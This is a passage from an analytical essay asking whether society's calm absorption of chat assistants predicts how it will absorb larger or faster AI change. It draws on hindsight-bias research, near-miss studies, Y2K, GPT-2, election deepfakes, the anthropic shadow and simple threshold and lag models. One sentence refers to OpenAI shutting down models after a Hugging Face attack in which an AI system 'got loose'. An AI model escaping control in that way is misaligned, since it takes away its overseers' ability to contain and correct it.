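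Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, seem to give quite different estimates of the strength of hindsight bias. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of d = 0.39, meaning that people who knew the outcome gave answers 0.39 standard deviations higher, on average, than people who did not. If the answers follow a bell curve, a typical person who knows the outcome gives it a higher likelihood than about 65% of people who don't know it would. In *The hindsight bias*, Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) combined 122 studies and reported a correlation of r = 0.17, which they called small.

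The two figures are on different scales, but the meta-analyses nearly agree, because a correlation of 0.17 is equivalent to a d of about 0.35 for two groups of equal size. The effect is probably smaller for real events, because both meta-analyses found especially large effects for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham estimated that hindsight bias might change the decisions of between none and about a quarter of people, depending on how familiar the task was and what kind of outcome they learned about.

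Attempts to repeat the 1975 experiment have had mixed results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen and colleagues, 2021) includes a rerun, with 890 participants, of the version in which people try to ignore the ending. The effect was 0.60, larger than the average in either meta-analysis. But FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, also lists two failures, by Pinto in 2024 and by Seda and colleagues in 2025. Two failures are weak evidence against such a large body of research, but they are a reason not to rely too heavily on this one experiment. Hindsight bias is real but fairly modest, and it is unlikely to explain by itself why somebody feels calm about a very large change.

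### Remembering lockdown

The students in these experiments had no part in the Gurkha war or Nixon's visits. The Covid-19 lockdowns disrupted almost everyone's life, and researchers had asked people about them at the time. Droit-Volet, Martinelli and colleagues (2023), in *Experience and memory of time and emotions two years after the start*, surveyed the same 469 French adults during each of the country's three lockdowns and again in mid-2022, when no restrictions remained. In the last survey they also asked people to recall how they had felt in each lockdown. The averages for the first lockdown, on scales from 1 to 7, were:

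| | Answer in April 2020 | The same period recalled in 2022 | Current state in 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed at which time seemed to pass | 4.24 | 4.82 | 4.38 |
| Quality of sleep | 4.21 | 4.47 | 4.55 |
| Regularity of daily routine | 4.53 | 4.86 | 5.06 |
| Boredom | 3.46 | 3.05 | 2.64 |
| Happiness | 4.10 | 3.82 | 4.59 |

People remembered sleeping better, keeping a steadier routine and being less bored than they had reported at the time. They also remembered less fear, anger and anxiety. All these shifts are small, under half a point, but most fit the idea that memory makes past upheavals look smoother.

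People's memories of sleep, routine and boredom had moved towards how things were for them in 2022, but happiness was an exception. They remembered being less happy in lockdown than they had been, which was further from how they felt in 2022. Perhaps people assume they were unhappy because they know lockdown was supposed to be miserable, though the survey can't confirm this.

It is harder to show that people remember an upheaval as shorter than it was. Droit-Volet and colleagues asked how fast time had seemed to pass, not how long the lockdown had lasted. They report that time generally sped up in memory, but this was true only of the first lockdown. People remembered time in the second as passing more slowly than it had felt at the time, and in the third as passing at about the same speed. Studies in other countries found that many people remembered the first year or so of the pandemic as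 unusually long. Altman's two weeks may still be an example of an upheaval shrinking in memory, but the lockdown surveys are weak evidence that this happens in general.

### How present opinions change the past

Memory errors can also make the past look worse. *Historical narratives about the COVID-19 pandemic are motivationally biased* (Sprengholz, Henkel and colleagues, 2023) reports four studies with 10,776 people in 11 countries. In one of them, 1,644 German adults who had answered a survey in 2020 or early 2021 gave their current views in late 2022 and tried to recall their earlier answers.

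People's memories of how they had rated their risk of infection followed their current estimate and had no clear relation to their original rating. Vaccinated people remembered rating the risk at 4.30 out of 7, when they had rated it at 3.68. Unvaccinated people tended to remember a lower rating than they had given. Both errors were larger among people who considered their vaccination status an important part of their identity. So the vaccinated majority remembered the pandemic as more threatening than they had found it at the time, which is the opposite of smoothing.

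Sprengholz and colleagues then tried to correct these errors. In a study of 3,105 Germans and Austrians, they told some participants about other people's faulty recall and offered others better odds in a €100 lottery if they remembered accurately. Neither measure made a detectable difference. A larger reward worked better in a study of 906 vaccinated Germans. Half of them had a chance to win €25 each, with better odds the closer they came to their old answers, and their recall was less biased, though still not accurate. The reward did not improve their memory of what time of day they had filled in the original survey, which nobody has a reason to distort. This suggests that some of the bias came from what people wanted to believe, since a reward could not have helped people who had simply forgotten their answers.

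In the last study, new participants in ten countries estimated how many people in their country had considered Covid-19 a severe illness in spring 2020. Most participants guessed too low in eight of the countries, including the United Kingdom, where 97% did. This is closer to what we would expect if memory smooths past upheavals, because people seem to have forgotten how alarmed the public was. The evidence is only rough, since most people are probably poor at guessing survey results anyway.

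If memories of AI work in a similar way, people who like AI today should remember less alarm and disruption in 2023 than they would have reported then, and people who dislike it should remember more. The argument that society will absorb AI as it absorbed past advances would then appeal most to people whose memories best support it, and some critics would reject it because they remember events as worse than they were.

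None of these experiments asked about AI, so applying their results to it means extrapolating from wars, state visits and a pandemic. Memory errors could be larger or smaller for AI. They may be larger because people remember better what they thought about carefully at the time, and for many people ChatGPT was an item in the news rather than a disruption of their own lives. Researchers could test directly whether people misremember their early views of AI by asking those who answered surveys about it in 2022 or 2023 to recall their answers.

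### From memory to forecast

Suppose, then, that memories of the first years of chat assistants contain the same kinds of error. Each would affect the argument differently.

If people remember a disruption as shorter than it was, they will overestimate how fast institutions respond. New York's schools took four and a half months to reverse their ban on ChatGPT. Someone who remembers this as a couple of weeks will more easily believe that schools could keep up with AI that improved several times as fast.

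The argument needs to show both that chat assistants were a large shock and that society absorbed them without crisis. Remembering the disruption as milder than it was makes the second premise look stronger. It may not make the first look weaker, even though a milder disruption suggests a smaller shock, because people can judge the technology by using it or looking up how far it has advanced, but they judge the trouble it caused mostly from memory. They may therefore conclude that a large advance caused very little trouble.

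Forgetting past uncertainty can make people more confident while leaving them with less evidence. Take a person who in early 2023 saw a 30% chance of serious trouble and now remembers having put it at 10%. They will give too little credit to luck and overrate their own judgement, which makes the next confident forecast easier to believe. But they will also have lost the best evidence for the weak version of the argument, that people's fears tend to overshoot. Altman's version depends on readers remembering that a forecast of near-human AI once sounded wild. Hindsight bias would make that memory fade, leaving them with the less careful belief that society was always going to be fine.

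*Hindsight Bias*, a research review by Roese and Vohs (2012), separates three levels of the bias that this example combines. Memory distortion is misremembering one's own forecast ("I said it would happen"). Inevitability is a belief about the world ("it had to happen"), and foreseeability is a belief about oneself ("I knew it would happen"). Roese and Vohs link foreseeability most closely to overconfidence. They cite a horse-racing experiment in which people whom researchers had nudged towards hindsight bias became more confident and more willing to place similar bets.

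The argument from past absorption probably relies most on a belief in inevitability, because an outcome that had to happen once should happen again under similar conditions. In the 1970s Slovic and Fischhoff tested a version of this inference. They told some people the first result of a scientific experiment and asked how likely it was that repeating the experiment would give the same result. These people thought a repeat was more likely than did people who were only asked to imagine that first result. Chen and colleagues reran this study with 608 people, and FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* records that they found an effect of 0.40. So knowing that something has happened can make people expect it to happen again, even when they have learned nothing about why it happened.

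Roese and Vohs also describe "myopia," in which people stop looking for causes once they find a satisfying one. Society's adaptability is a satisfying explanation of why chat assistants caused no crisis, but other explanations are possible, and experiments on near misses suggest that people overlook luck especially easily. Someone who stops at adaptability will expect society to adapt again, without asking whether use will still be light next time.

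### When people cope better than they expect

Research on affective forecasting, people's prediction of their own future feelings, supports the optimists. Psychologists have often found that people expect bad events to upset them more, and for longer, than the events do. In *Immune Neglect* (1998), Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues asked assistant professors how happy they would be in the years after a university refused them tenure, a permanent post. Academics who had been refused tenure were much happier than the assistant professors expected to be. People seem to underestimate how readily they come to terms with bad news and to forget that most of the rest of their life will carry on.

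The lockdowns are another example. Earlier surveys that Droit-Volet and colleagues discuss found that after a few weeks of confinement people were sleeping better, had new routines and felt happier. If people also remember being less happy than they were, as the French participants did, they may never notice how well they coped and may be too gloomy about the next upheaval. This supports the weak version of the argument, that someone who dreads living with advanced AI should expect to feel somewhat better about it than they now imagine.

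The size of the correction is open to dispute. In *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012), Levine, Lench and colleagues argued that part of the error comes from how researchers ask the questions. People predict how they will feel about the event, but researchers later ask how they feel in general, when the event may not be on their minds.

Some losses also have lasting effects. In *Unemployment Alters the Set Point for Life Satisfaction* (2004), Lucas, Clark and colleagues used a German survey that had followed 24,000 people for up to 15 years. They found that people who lost their jobs did not, on average, fully regain their earlier satisfaction, even after they found new work. This matters here because losing work is one of the things people most fear from AI. In the French survey, depression scores had not clearly improved by 2022, but without scores from before the pandemic, it is impossible to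 tell how much of the depression the lockdowns caused.

All of this research is also about how people feel, so it is relevant to whether they will get used to more capable AI, but not to whether their institutions will absorb it.

### Correcting for hindsight

*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (Fischhoff, 2025) concludes that telling people about hindsight bias doesn't help, and suggests that helping them reconstruct how things looked at the time might work better. Roese and Vohs recommend asking people to explain how events could have turned out otherwise. In one study, doctors who had to give a reason for each competing diagnosis showed less hindsight bias, though they still showed some. Two or three alternatives are enough, because people who struggle to think of ten may decide that the real outcome was inevitable. However, Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was no smaller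 overall in studies where researchers had tried to reduce it.

Altman's thought experiment about 2020 is a partial version of this remedy, because he asks readers to recover their old uncertainty about the technology but not about how society would respond to it. To recover that too, they would need to explain, for example, how cheap machine-written fraud might have overwhelmed the banks in 2023, and then check what banks and the police wrote about it at the time. A plausible story wouldn't prove that a crisis had been close, but it would give them less reason to think the calm was guaranteed.

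## Does an avoided crisis show strength, preparation or luck?

When an expected crisis doesn't come, there are four common explanations. The hazard may have been weaker than people feared, people may have prepared for it, or they may have been lucky. Society may also have been robust, meaning that its ordinary institutions and habits would have coped without special preparation or luck. More than one of these can be true, but they lead to different forecasts of how society would handle a stronger hazard.

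If a crisis was avoided because the hazard was weak, that shows little about what a strong hazard would do. If it was avoided because people prepared, society will probably cope again only if somebody does enough work in time, and a stronger hazard will usually need more work. If people were lucky, the odds are no better next time. If a disaster has a 10% chance of happening each year, there is still about a 66% chance of four calm years in a row, so the four years since ChatGPT's release can't rule out a risk of that size. Only robustness directly supports the argument that society will adapt to AI because it absorbed past advances, and it shows only that society could withstand a hazard as large as the one it met.

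Looking at who escaped harm can sometimes show whether strength, preparation or luck prevented a disaster. If preparation did, people who didn't prepare should have suffered. If luck did, similar people should have had very different outcomes. If society's strength did, there should be signs that things went wrong and people fixed them.

### How people judge lucky escapes

A near miss is an event that could well have ended in disaster but did not, partly by chance. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, tested whether people treat near misses as warnings or as successes. They asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a manager who had cut corners on an unmanned spacecraft. In one version, the mission went well. In another, a design flaw caused trouble, but the craft survived because the sun happened to be in the right position. In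 the third, the craft was lost. People rated the lucky manager about as highly as the one whose mission went well, and much higher than the one who lost the craft, although all three had made the same decisions.

In a second experiment, people operating a simulated Mars rover had to decide whether to drive on when a severe sandstorm was almost certain. They all knew that such a storm had a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels, and some also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. About three-quarters of those who knew about the earlier storms drove on, compared with 13% of the others, according to Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen's Harvard Business Review article *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2011).

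Feeling safer after a run of escapes may be reasonable. If each storm had a 40% chance of wrecking the rover, it would survive three in a row only about 22% of the time, so three escapes are some evidence that the 40% is too high. But Dillon and Tinsley found that people could accept the official risk and still feel safer and act as if it were smaller.

Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) extended the test to decisions about flood insurance and hurricane evacuation in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*. Their participants included members of the public and experts on risk and natural disasters. Newswise reported that in both groups, people who had escaped a flood by chance chose less insurance than people with no such experience, and some chose none. People who had escaped an earlier storm by chance were also less willing to evacuate.

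A near miss can make people more or less cautious, depending on how they interpret it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) distinguishes resilient near misses, which people see as disasters that did not occur, from vulnerable ones, which they see as disasters that almost happened. In scenarios about evacuating a home, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water, resilient near misses led people to take more risks, while vulnerable ones encouraged precautions.

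Whether a near miss leads people to prepare seems to depend largely on whether it did visible damage. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) told people about an earlier hurricane that had nearly caused harm. Those who heard of no damage were less likely to protect themselves than either those who heard of some damage or those who heard nothing about an earlier storm. Hearing of no damage made people more optimistic in general but did not change their appetite for risk.

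People can take OpenAI's shutdown of the models behind the Hugging Face attack as proof that the safeguards work, or they can take the attack itself as a warning, because an AI system got loose. Which reading is better depends on how easily the shutdown could have failed, and its success alone doesn't show that.

Hypothetical choices may also exaggerate the effect. Dillon describes a 1998 study by Dow and Cutter of people in South Carolina who evacuated for Hurricane Bertha in 1996, which hit North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the unnecessary evacuation played only a minor part in their decisions. The research shows that many people would probably have counted chat assistants as a success if they were a near miss, but it doesn't show whether they were.

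### The Year 2000 problem

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. In the late 1990s, people feared that this would stop payrolls, ground aircraft and cut off electricity. Governments and companies spent several years checking and rewriting code. Americans alone spent about $100 billion, according to *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. A 2009 retrospective in Slate put the world total between $300 billion and $500 billion.

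Very little went wrong on the day. Some Medicare payments were late, some credit card companies billed customers twice, and a spy satellite system lost some of its capability. The committee concluded that the danger had been real and the spending necessary.

To test whether preparation averted a Y2K crisis, *The Y2K scare* (2005) looks at countries and organisations that did much less. Its author, the economist John Quiggin, was already a sceptic before 2000. Italy's official Year 2000 body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. Much of Eastern Europe almost ignored it. Taskforce 2000, a British campaign group, advised travellers to stay out of Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around New Year. These countries had no serious failures either, and small firms and schools that had done nothing reopened with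 few problems. Quiggin concluded that most of the money was wasted and that most organisations could have waited for something to break and then fixed it.

He also argued that people could have known this by the middle of 1999. The consultancy Gartner had forecast that 35% of failures would happen that year, which implied about twice as many in 2000. But no critical system had failed in 1999, so the same ratio implied that none would fail in 2000. That inference is a bit hasty, since a fault that appears in an accounting system in 1999 may be quite unlike one that appears in a power station when the date changes to 2000. Still, the lack of critical failures was a good reason to think the forecasts were too high.

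Defenders of the repairs have several replies. The Senate committee thought that late starters had benefited from American tools and experience, had done more work in the last two months of 1999 than outsiders realised, and had staff ready to run systems by hand. Many late starters turned their computers' clocks back. Robin Guenier, the head of Taskforce 2000, pointed out that large companies in Italy and Spain had worked on the problem even if their governments said little about it. Quiggin replied that Italy was full of computers, and that if a country could rely on other people's work, Australia should have done the same and saved most of its estimated A$12 billion.

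Guenier (2000), in *Y2K aftermath*, argued that those who did little were lucky, like a homeowner without insurance whose house doesn't burn down. But luck becomes a poor explanation when many unprepared firms all escape serious failure. If a thousand such firms had each had an independent 1% chance of serious failure, about ten would have failed, and the chance of none failing would have been less than one in 20,000. Companies had good reasons to keep quiet about their problems, so some are certainly missing from the record, though a power grid failure is unlikely to be.

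The evidence mostly suggests that the hazard was weak, at least for the disasters people feared most. According to the Senate committee's own figures, forecasters had expected 2% to 3% of the chips built into machinery to fail, but tests in late 1999 suggested 0.001%, at least 2,000 times fewer. Preparation probably mattered more for the large, old systems that banks and governments ran, though it is hard to say how much more. Leon Kappelman, who worked on several technical committees at the time, told Slate that 80% to 90% of the money was well spent, but nobody has done a study to check this.

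Some evidence also points to robustness. In surveys before 1 January 2000, more than 70% of companies said they had already had Year 2000 glitches, and the public had noticed almost none of them. Organisations were used to computers breaking down, and a firm whose billing program failed could write invoices by hand for a week. This supports the argument from past absorption, but only for faults that people can notice, contain and repair one at a time.

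Quiggin also noticed that officials who recommended expensive repairs could credit the repairs if nothing happened, while officials who recommended waiting would be blamed if anything did. A calm outcome can't by itself vindicate the people who prepared, because they would have claimed credit whether or not the repairs were needed. Claims about AI safety work face the same difficulty.

### GPT-2

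In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but released only a small version. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that the company feared people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

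The company watched public forums for signs of trouble during those nine months. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reported finding discussion of misuse but no direct misuse. The people discussing it seemed to understand little about machine learning, and the discussion had died down by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues also said that such monitoring would probably miss governments and sophisticated criminals.

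Both sides of the debate about caution now often cite GPT-2, and the argument revived in 2026 when Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, treats GPT-2 as the start of a routine of "scare, hype, release". Others value its staged release as practice. The engineer Chip Huyen, quoted in The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, doubted that the staged release had achieved much, because others could easily copy the work, but thought it might set a useful precedent.

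Both sides can be right, because sceptics are judging the outcome and supporters are judging the decision. The feared harm didn't happen, but OpenAI accepted a nine-month delay before anyone knew that. The outcome is one more example of people fearing more harm than occurred. That gives a little support to the weak version of the argument from past absorption, but it doesn't show that the precaution was unreasonable.

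The lack of harm also doesn't show that withholding the full GPT-2 model worked. If withholding it had prevented a flood of fake news, the flood should have come once the full model was public, and it didn't. Other groups had also built similar models before then. The best explanation is that the hazard was weak. GPT-2 took a few tries to produce a good passage, wandered off its subject, and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as models became more reliable and coherent. Models soon improved in both ways, so the lack of harm in 2019 is poor evidence about GPT-2's successors.

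But the model's writing was already fairly persuasive. When OpenAI released the full version, it reported that people surveyed rated the text's credibility at 6.91 out of 10. If convincing text was available and hardly anyone misused it, perhaps something other than the difficulty of writing lies held propagandists back.

### The 2024 elections

The 2024 elections were a harder test of that idea. More than half the world's population lived in countries with major elections that year, and anyone could now make convincing fake images, voices and videos.

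Kapoor and Narayanan's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2024) examined every case in a database compiled by WIRED magazine. In 39 of the 78, nobody was trying to deceive. One candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a copy of his own voice to speak to voters. For each of the other 39, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that a similar fake would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI. Another project found that in the United States, cheap fakes, such as ordinary videos slowed down or cut misleadingly, were seven times as common as AI-made ones.

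Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute confirmed 16 cases of viral AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election and 11 in the European elections, according to Carter's *No Evidence That AI Misinformation Impacted UK Election Results*. They found far more in the American campaign, though Gilbert + Tobin, a law firm that reviewed their report, quotes them as calling even that volume relatively moderate. Computing's *AI-generated content amplified harmful narratives during global elections* reports that they found no conclusive evidence that AI had directly changed the outcome of any major election.

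A lack of evidence that fakes changed a result is weaker than evidence that they had no effect. A fake that moved half a percent of voters could decide a close race, and nobody could separate its effect from everything else that happened that week. The databases also contain only cases that somebody noticed. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) also reports that deceptive use in 2024 fell short of what researchers had expected, but mentions a few fraudulent deepfakes that people considered influential. Its study of Taiwan and India found a wider range of uses than fact-checkers and journalists had been looking for.

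*Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues, 2025) avoids part of this problem by searching ordinary posts instead of collecting notorious cases. The study ran an automatic detector over 187,778 posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit. It found that 5.9% of election-related images were deepfakes, but most were harmless or had nothing to do with politics. Harmful ones drew only 0.1% of all views on X. Realistic fabrications were less common than other deepfakes but attracted more engagement, so deepfakes might attract more engagement as the tools improve.

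The most famous fake of 2024 was a phone call in which an AI copy of President Biden's voice told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. According to PolitiFact, the man who made the recording told reporters it took 20 minutes and cost $1. The call was quickly exposed, and the Federal Communications Commission fined the political consultant behind it $6 million under robocall rules that long predate AI voices. The quick exposure and the fine look like evidence of robustness. PolitiFact adds that the call stood out partly because nobody repeated it, but it is hard to know whether the fine deterred others.

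Overall, the evidence suggests that the hazard was weak, but the reason Kapoor and Narayanan give for its weakness is close to robustness. They argue that making false material was already easy and that getting people to see and believe it is hard. People mostly accept falsehoods that fit what they already think, and additional fakes compete for the same audience. If this is right, better fakes won't matter much either, so the calm of 2024 supports a forecast about stronger tools of the same kind. Of the three cases, this one most supports the argument from past absorption.

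The forecast covers better fakes, but not AI that changes how persuasion works, for instance by holding a long conversation with each undecided voter. It also leaves out slower damage, such as a gradual loss of trust. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) summarises earlier research as showing that deepfakes are more likely to erode trust in elections and the media than to change how people feel about a particular candidate. Over many elections, voters could gradually stop believing the results even if deepfakes never changed one.

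### Catastrophes that leave no observers

In all three cases people could look back and see whether a disaster had happened, which would be impossible after a catastrophe that killed everyone. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that this makes the historical record misleading about the worst risks. For example, the record of asteroid impacts or huge volcanic eruptions can't include a recent one large enough to have prevented humans from existing.

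In their simplest model, a catastrophe had probability P of happening in some past period, and people had probability Q of surviving it if it did. Among the possible histories in which people still exist, the share that include the catastrophe is PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

Suppose the catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening (P) and people have a 10% chance of surviving it (Q). Out of 100 histories, 50 avoid the catastrophe and five include it but have survivors. The catastrophe therefore appears in only five of the 55 histories that anyone is left to study, or about 9%. Survivors who estimated the risk from how often such events appear in their past would tend to put it at about 9% instead of 50%. The error grows as the catastrophe becomes less survivable, and a catastrophe that nobody could survive would never appear in any survivor's past.

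The main objection to the anthropic shadow is that survivors should also count their own survival as evidence. The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that the shadow is not a bias. If a catastrophe would certainly kill everyone, people have a 50% chance of surviving when its probability is 50% and a 99% chance when its probability is 1%. Their survival therefore favours the lower probability by about two to one. Someone watching safely from another planet would draw the same conclusion. The shadow appears only if people take their survival for granted and look at the rest of the record.

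A thought experiment by the philosopher John Leslie makes the objection more intuitive. A prisoner faces a firing squad of many expert marksmen, hears the shots and finds that they have all missed. The prisoner could not have observed any other outcome, but still has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. Philosophers disagree about how far this reasoning extends to the existence of a whole species, because it depends on whether people may treat their own existence as something that might not have happened. For a risk to people who already exist, like the prisoner, both intuition and the arithmetic seem to support the objection.

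Whoever is right, the anthropic shadow does not apply to survivable crises. If chat assistants had brought down the banks in 2023, nearly everyone would still be here to remember it. When Q is close to 100%, the formula returns roughly P, and the record is as informative about the risk as any other record of that length. Someone who argues that AI won't break the payments system because it hasn't yet therefore doesn't have to address the anthropic shadow, as they would if they were arguing that AI won't kill everyone.

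## How much does surviving one change say about a larger or faster one?

How a society handled past trouble is good evidence about how it will handle more trouble of the same kind. The argument from past absorption is a harder inference, because it is about changes that are larger, faster or both.

In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Bertrand Russell gave the standard warning about trusting an unbroken record. A man feeds a chicken every day of its life until he wrings its neck. If each feeding made the chicken more confident of another, its confidence was highest just before he killed it.

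If this story by itself counts against optimism about AI, it also counts against every other prediction based on experience. In *On Induction*, the chapter it comes from, Russell argues that nobody can prove from experience that the future will resemble the past. People have experience of "past futures", he writes, but not of "future futures". Altman relies on a past future when he compares how 2025 looked from 2020 with how it turned out. People who warn about AI by pointing to history also rely on past futures, as does anyone who expects the sun to rise.

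Russell's more useful remark is that a probability is always relative to some data. Someone who has seen only white swans can reasonably think that all swans are probably white. If they then learn that colour varies a great deal within many species, they should become less sure, even without seeing a black swan. The chicken was missing a similar fact, the man's reason for feeding it. For chat assistants, the equivalent fact is the reason no crisis happened.

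### Repeating the same trial

In the eighteenth century, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how confident an unbroken record of success should make someone who knows nothing else. Suppose that all n trials so far have succeeded, that the chance of success is the same each time, and that every chance from 0% to 100% seemed equally likely before the first trial. Under his rule of succession, the probability that the next trial will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2).

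Under those assumptions, the probability of n successes in a row is 1/(n + 1), and the probability of n + 1 in a row is 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second by the first gives the rule that, after n successes in a row, the probability of another is (n + 1)/(n + 2). By this rule, one success makes the next about 67% likely, and a chicken that has been fed on 100 mornings out of 100 has a 101/102 chance, or about 99%, of being fed the next morning.

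Four years have passed since ChatGPT's release, so the rule gives a fifth year without a crisis a probability of 5/6, or 83%. Counting 48 months instead gives 98% for the next month. The choice of unit matters less over longer periods. After n calm periods, the probability of m more is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), so another four calm years are 56% likely when counted in years and 51% likely when counted in months, which is less reassuring than four uneventful years might feel. These figures are low partly because Laplace's starting point gives a lot of weight to frequent disasters, and anyone with good reason to think crises are rare would start with a higher probability of calm.

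The rule applies only to repeats of the same kind of trial, because n counts successes and the rule has no term for how difficult each one was. The chicken's hundredth feeding and its slaughter both happened in the morning, but they were different kinds of trial. The rule is a fair rough guide if AI in 2028 mostly answers questions and drafts text, as it did in 2023, but if AI does most of the work of a large company, a forecaster needs a model that includes the size of the shock.

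### A larger shock

A simple way to include size is to treat adaptive capacity as a fixed but unknown threshold, C. Society absorbs any shock smaller than C and has a crisis if the shock is larger. Let the shock from chat assistants have size 1. (All the numbers in this model and the later ones are illustrative. There is no accepted unit for social shocks, and the models are useful mainly for showing how the answers change with the assumptions.)

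The calculation requires a prior, a set of probabilities for C before the shock arrives. Someone who doesn't know C even to within a factor of ten might use a log-uniform prior, which makes every tenfold range equally likely. If C lies between 0.1 and 100, the ranges 0.1 to 1, 1 to 10, and 10 to 100 each have a probability of one-third, so the initial probability that society could survive a shock of size 10 is also one-third.

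Then society survives the shock of size 1. This rules out the lowest range and leaves the other two equally likely. The probability of surviving a shock ten times larger rises from 1/3 to 1/2, so optimists are right that the experience counts for something. But surviving more shocks of size 1 would rule out nothing further. After 50 successes, Laplace's rule would make the next one 98% likely, while the threshold model would still put the probability of surviving the larger shock at 50%.

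The same prior gives an 85% chance of surviving a shock twice as large as the one already survived, 76% for one three times as large and 26% for one 30 times as large. So the past record is quite a good guide to slightly larger shocks, but it gets steadily less reliable as the shocks get larger.

The table shows how much the prior matters. It gives the probability of surviving a shock of size 10 under four priors, before and after society has survived a shock of size 1.

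| Prior for C | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log-uniform, 0.1 to 100 | 33% | 50% |
| Log-uniform, 0.1 to 1,000 | 50% | 67% |
| Log-uniform, 0.1 to 20 | 13% | 23% |
| Uniform, 0.1 to 100 | 90% | 91% |

The last prior spreads the probability evenly over amounts instead of over tenfold ranges, which puts about nine-tenths of it above 10. A person who begins there ends up very confident, but the experience of chat assistants has changed their confidence by only one percentage point. If they cite that experience as their reason, they are mistaken, because nearly all of their confidence came from the prior. The same is true of a pessimist who begins with a low ceiling on C.

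The probability also depends on how large the first shock really was. If it was only half as large as people think, because so many of them used chat assistants lightly, the first prior gives a 43% probability of surviving the same future advance, instead of 50%. If the shock was a tenth of its supposed size, surviving it ruled out nothing, and the probability is still 33%.

Altman has defended releasing AI in stages so that society can adjust. In this model, smaller steps don't improve the odds of reaching size 10. Going first to about 3.2 and then to 10 gives a 75% chance of surviving the first step and a 67% chance of surviving the second, for a combined 50%, the same as going straight to 10. The benefit of stages must come from factors the model leaves out. People might see signs of strain after the first step and stop, or build up capacity before the next.

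### Testing a bridge

Engineers make a similar inference when they proof-load a bridge, placing a heavy load on it to show that it can carry traffic safely. If the bridge holds, they rule out every strength below the test load and scale up the probabilities of the rest. This is the same step as ruling out the lowest range for C.

*Time-dependent reliability assessment of existing concrete bridges with varying knowledge levels* (de Vries, Lantsoght and colleagues, 2023) applies the method to an imaginary Dutch motorway bridge from 1960. In an average year, the heaviest traffic on the bridge produces a bending moment, a measure of how strongly the load bends the deck, of 1,150 kilonewton metres. The paper uses a standard that corresponds to roughly a 1 in 30,000 chance of failure each year.

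Every lorry that crosses a bridge tests its strength a little. When engineers assumed that they knew very little about one bridge's strength, 60 years of traffic still left it with about a 1 in 160 chance of failing in the next year, nearly 200 times the acceptable figure. A proof load of 1,800 kilonewton metres, 57% more than the usual yearly maximum, reduced the risk to about 1 in 8,000. To meet the standard for the following decade, they needed a load of 2,050 kilonewton metres.

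De Vries and colleagues also tried four priors for the bridge's strength, in a simpler version without ageing. After a successful test at 1,800, the chance of failure in the next year ranged from about 1 in 25,000 to about 1 in 110,000, a modest spread for such different starting assumptions. The prior had limited influence because the test load was well above the bridge's normal traffic. The argument from past absorption goes from a lighter load to a heavier one, so its conclusion depends heavily on the prior.

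Two other points from the bridge example also apply to societies. Knowing how the bridge was built reduced the test load it needed in 2020 from 2,050 to 1,800, so understanding why something is strong can partly replace a severe test. A past test also becomes less informative over time, because the bridge loses about 0.25% of its strength a year once it starts to deteriorate, while the traffic load slowly rises. The engineers chose these rates so that the bridge would fall below the standard around 2020, but the point holds for any structure that weakens while its load grows.

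Proof loading is also dangerous, so engineers close off the area under the bridge and stop if they see cracks, excessive strain or other signs of distress. Nobody can move people to safety while testing how much change their society can take.

### A faster change

The threshold model has no clock in it, so it can't say whether ten years of change would be harder to absorb in one. For that, let y be the total amount of change so far and x the amount society has adjusted to. The difference, y − x, is the adaptation lag. Suppose that society adjusts faster the further behind it is:

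dx/dt = (y − x)/τ

Here τ is the response time. After a single sudden change, society closes about 63% of the gap within one response time and about 86% within two.

Now let change arrive at a steady rate r for a time T. The lag grows by r each year because of new change and shrinks by the lag divided by τ because of adjustment. It therefore climbs towards rτ, where the two balance. If change stops after time T, the peak lag is:

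rτ(1 − e^(−T/τ))

If the response time is two years and ten units of change arrive over ten years, r is 1 and the peak lag is about 2.0. If the same ten units arrive in one year, r is 10 and the peak lag is about 7.9, so society falls about four times as far behind solely because the change is faster.

If society can tolerate a lag of 5, it absorbs the slow change easily and fails to absorb the fast one. In the fast case, the lag passes 5 after about seven months and stays above it for 16 months, although the change lasts only 12 months. To keep the lag at 5 or below, the response time would have to fall from two years to about seven and a half months. With a response time of half a year, the lag would peak at 4.3.

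Speed matters only when the total change is large enough. If there had been four units of change instead of ten, society could have fallen at most four units behind, even if all four had arrived overnight. So people who think AI will change fairly little overall don't need to worry about how fast that change comes.

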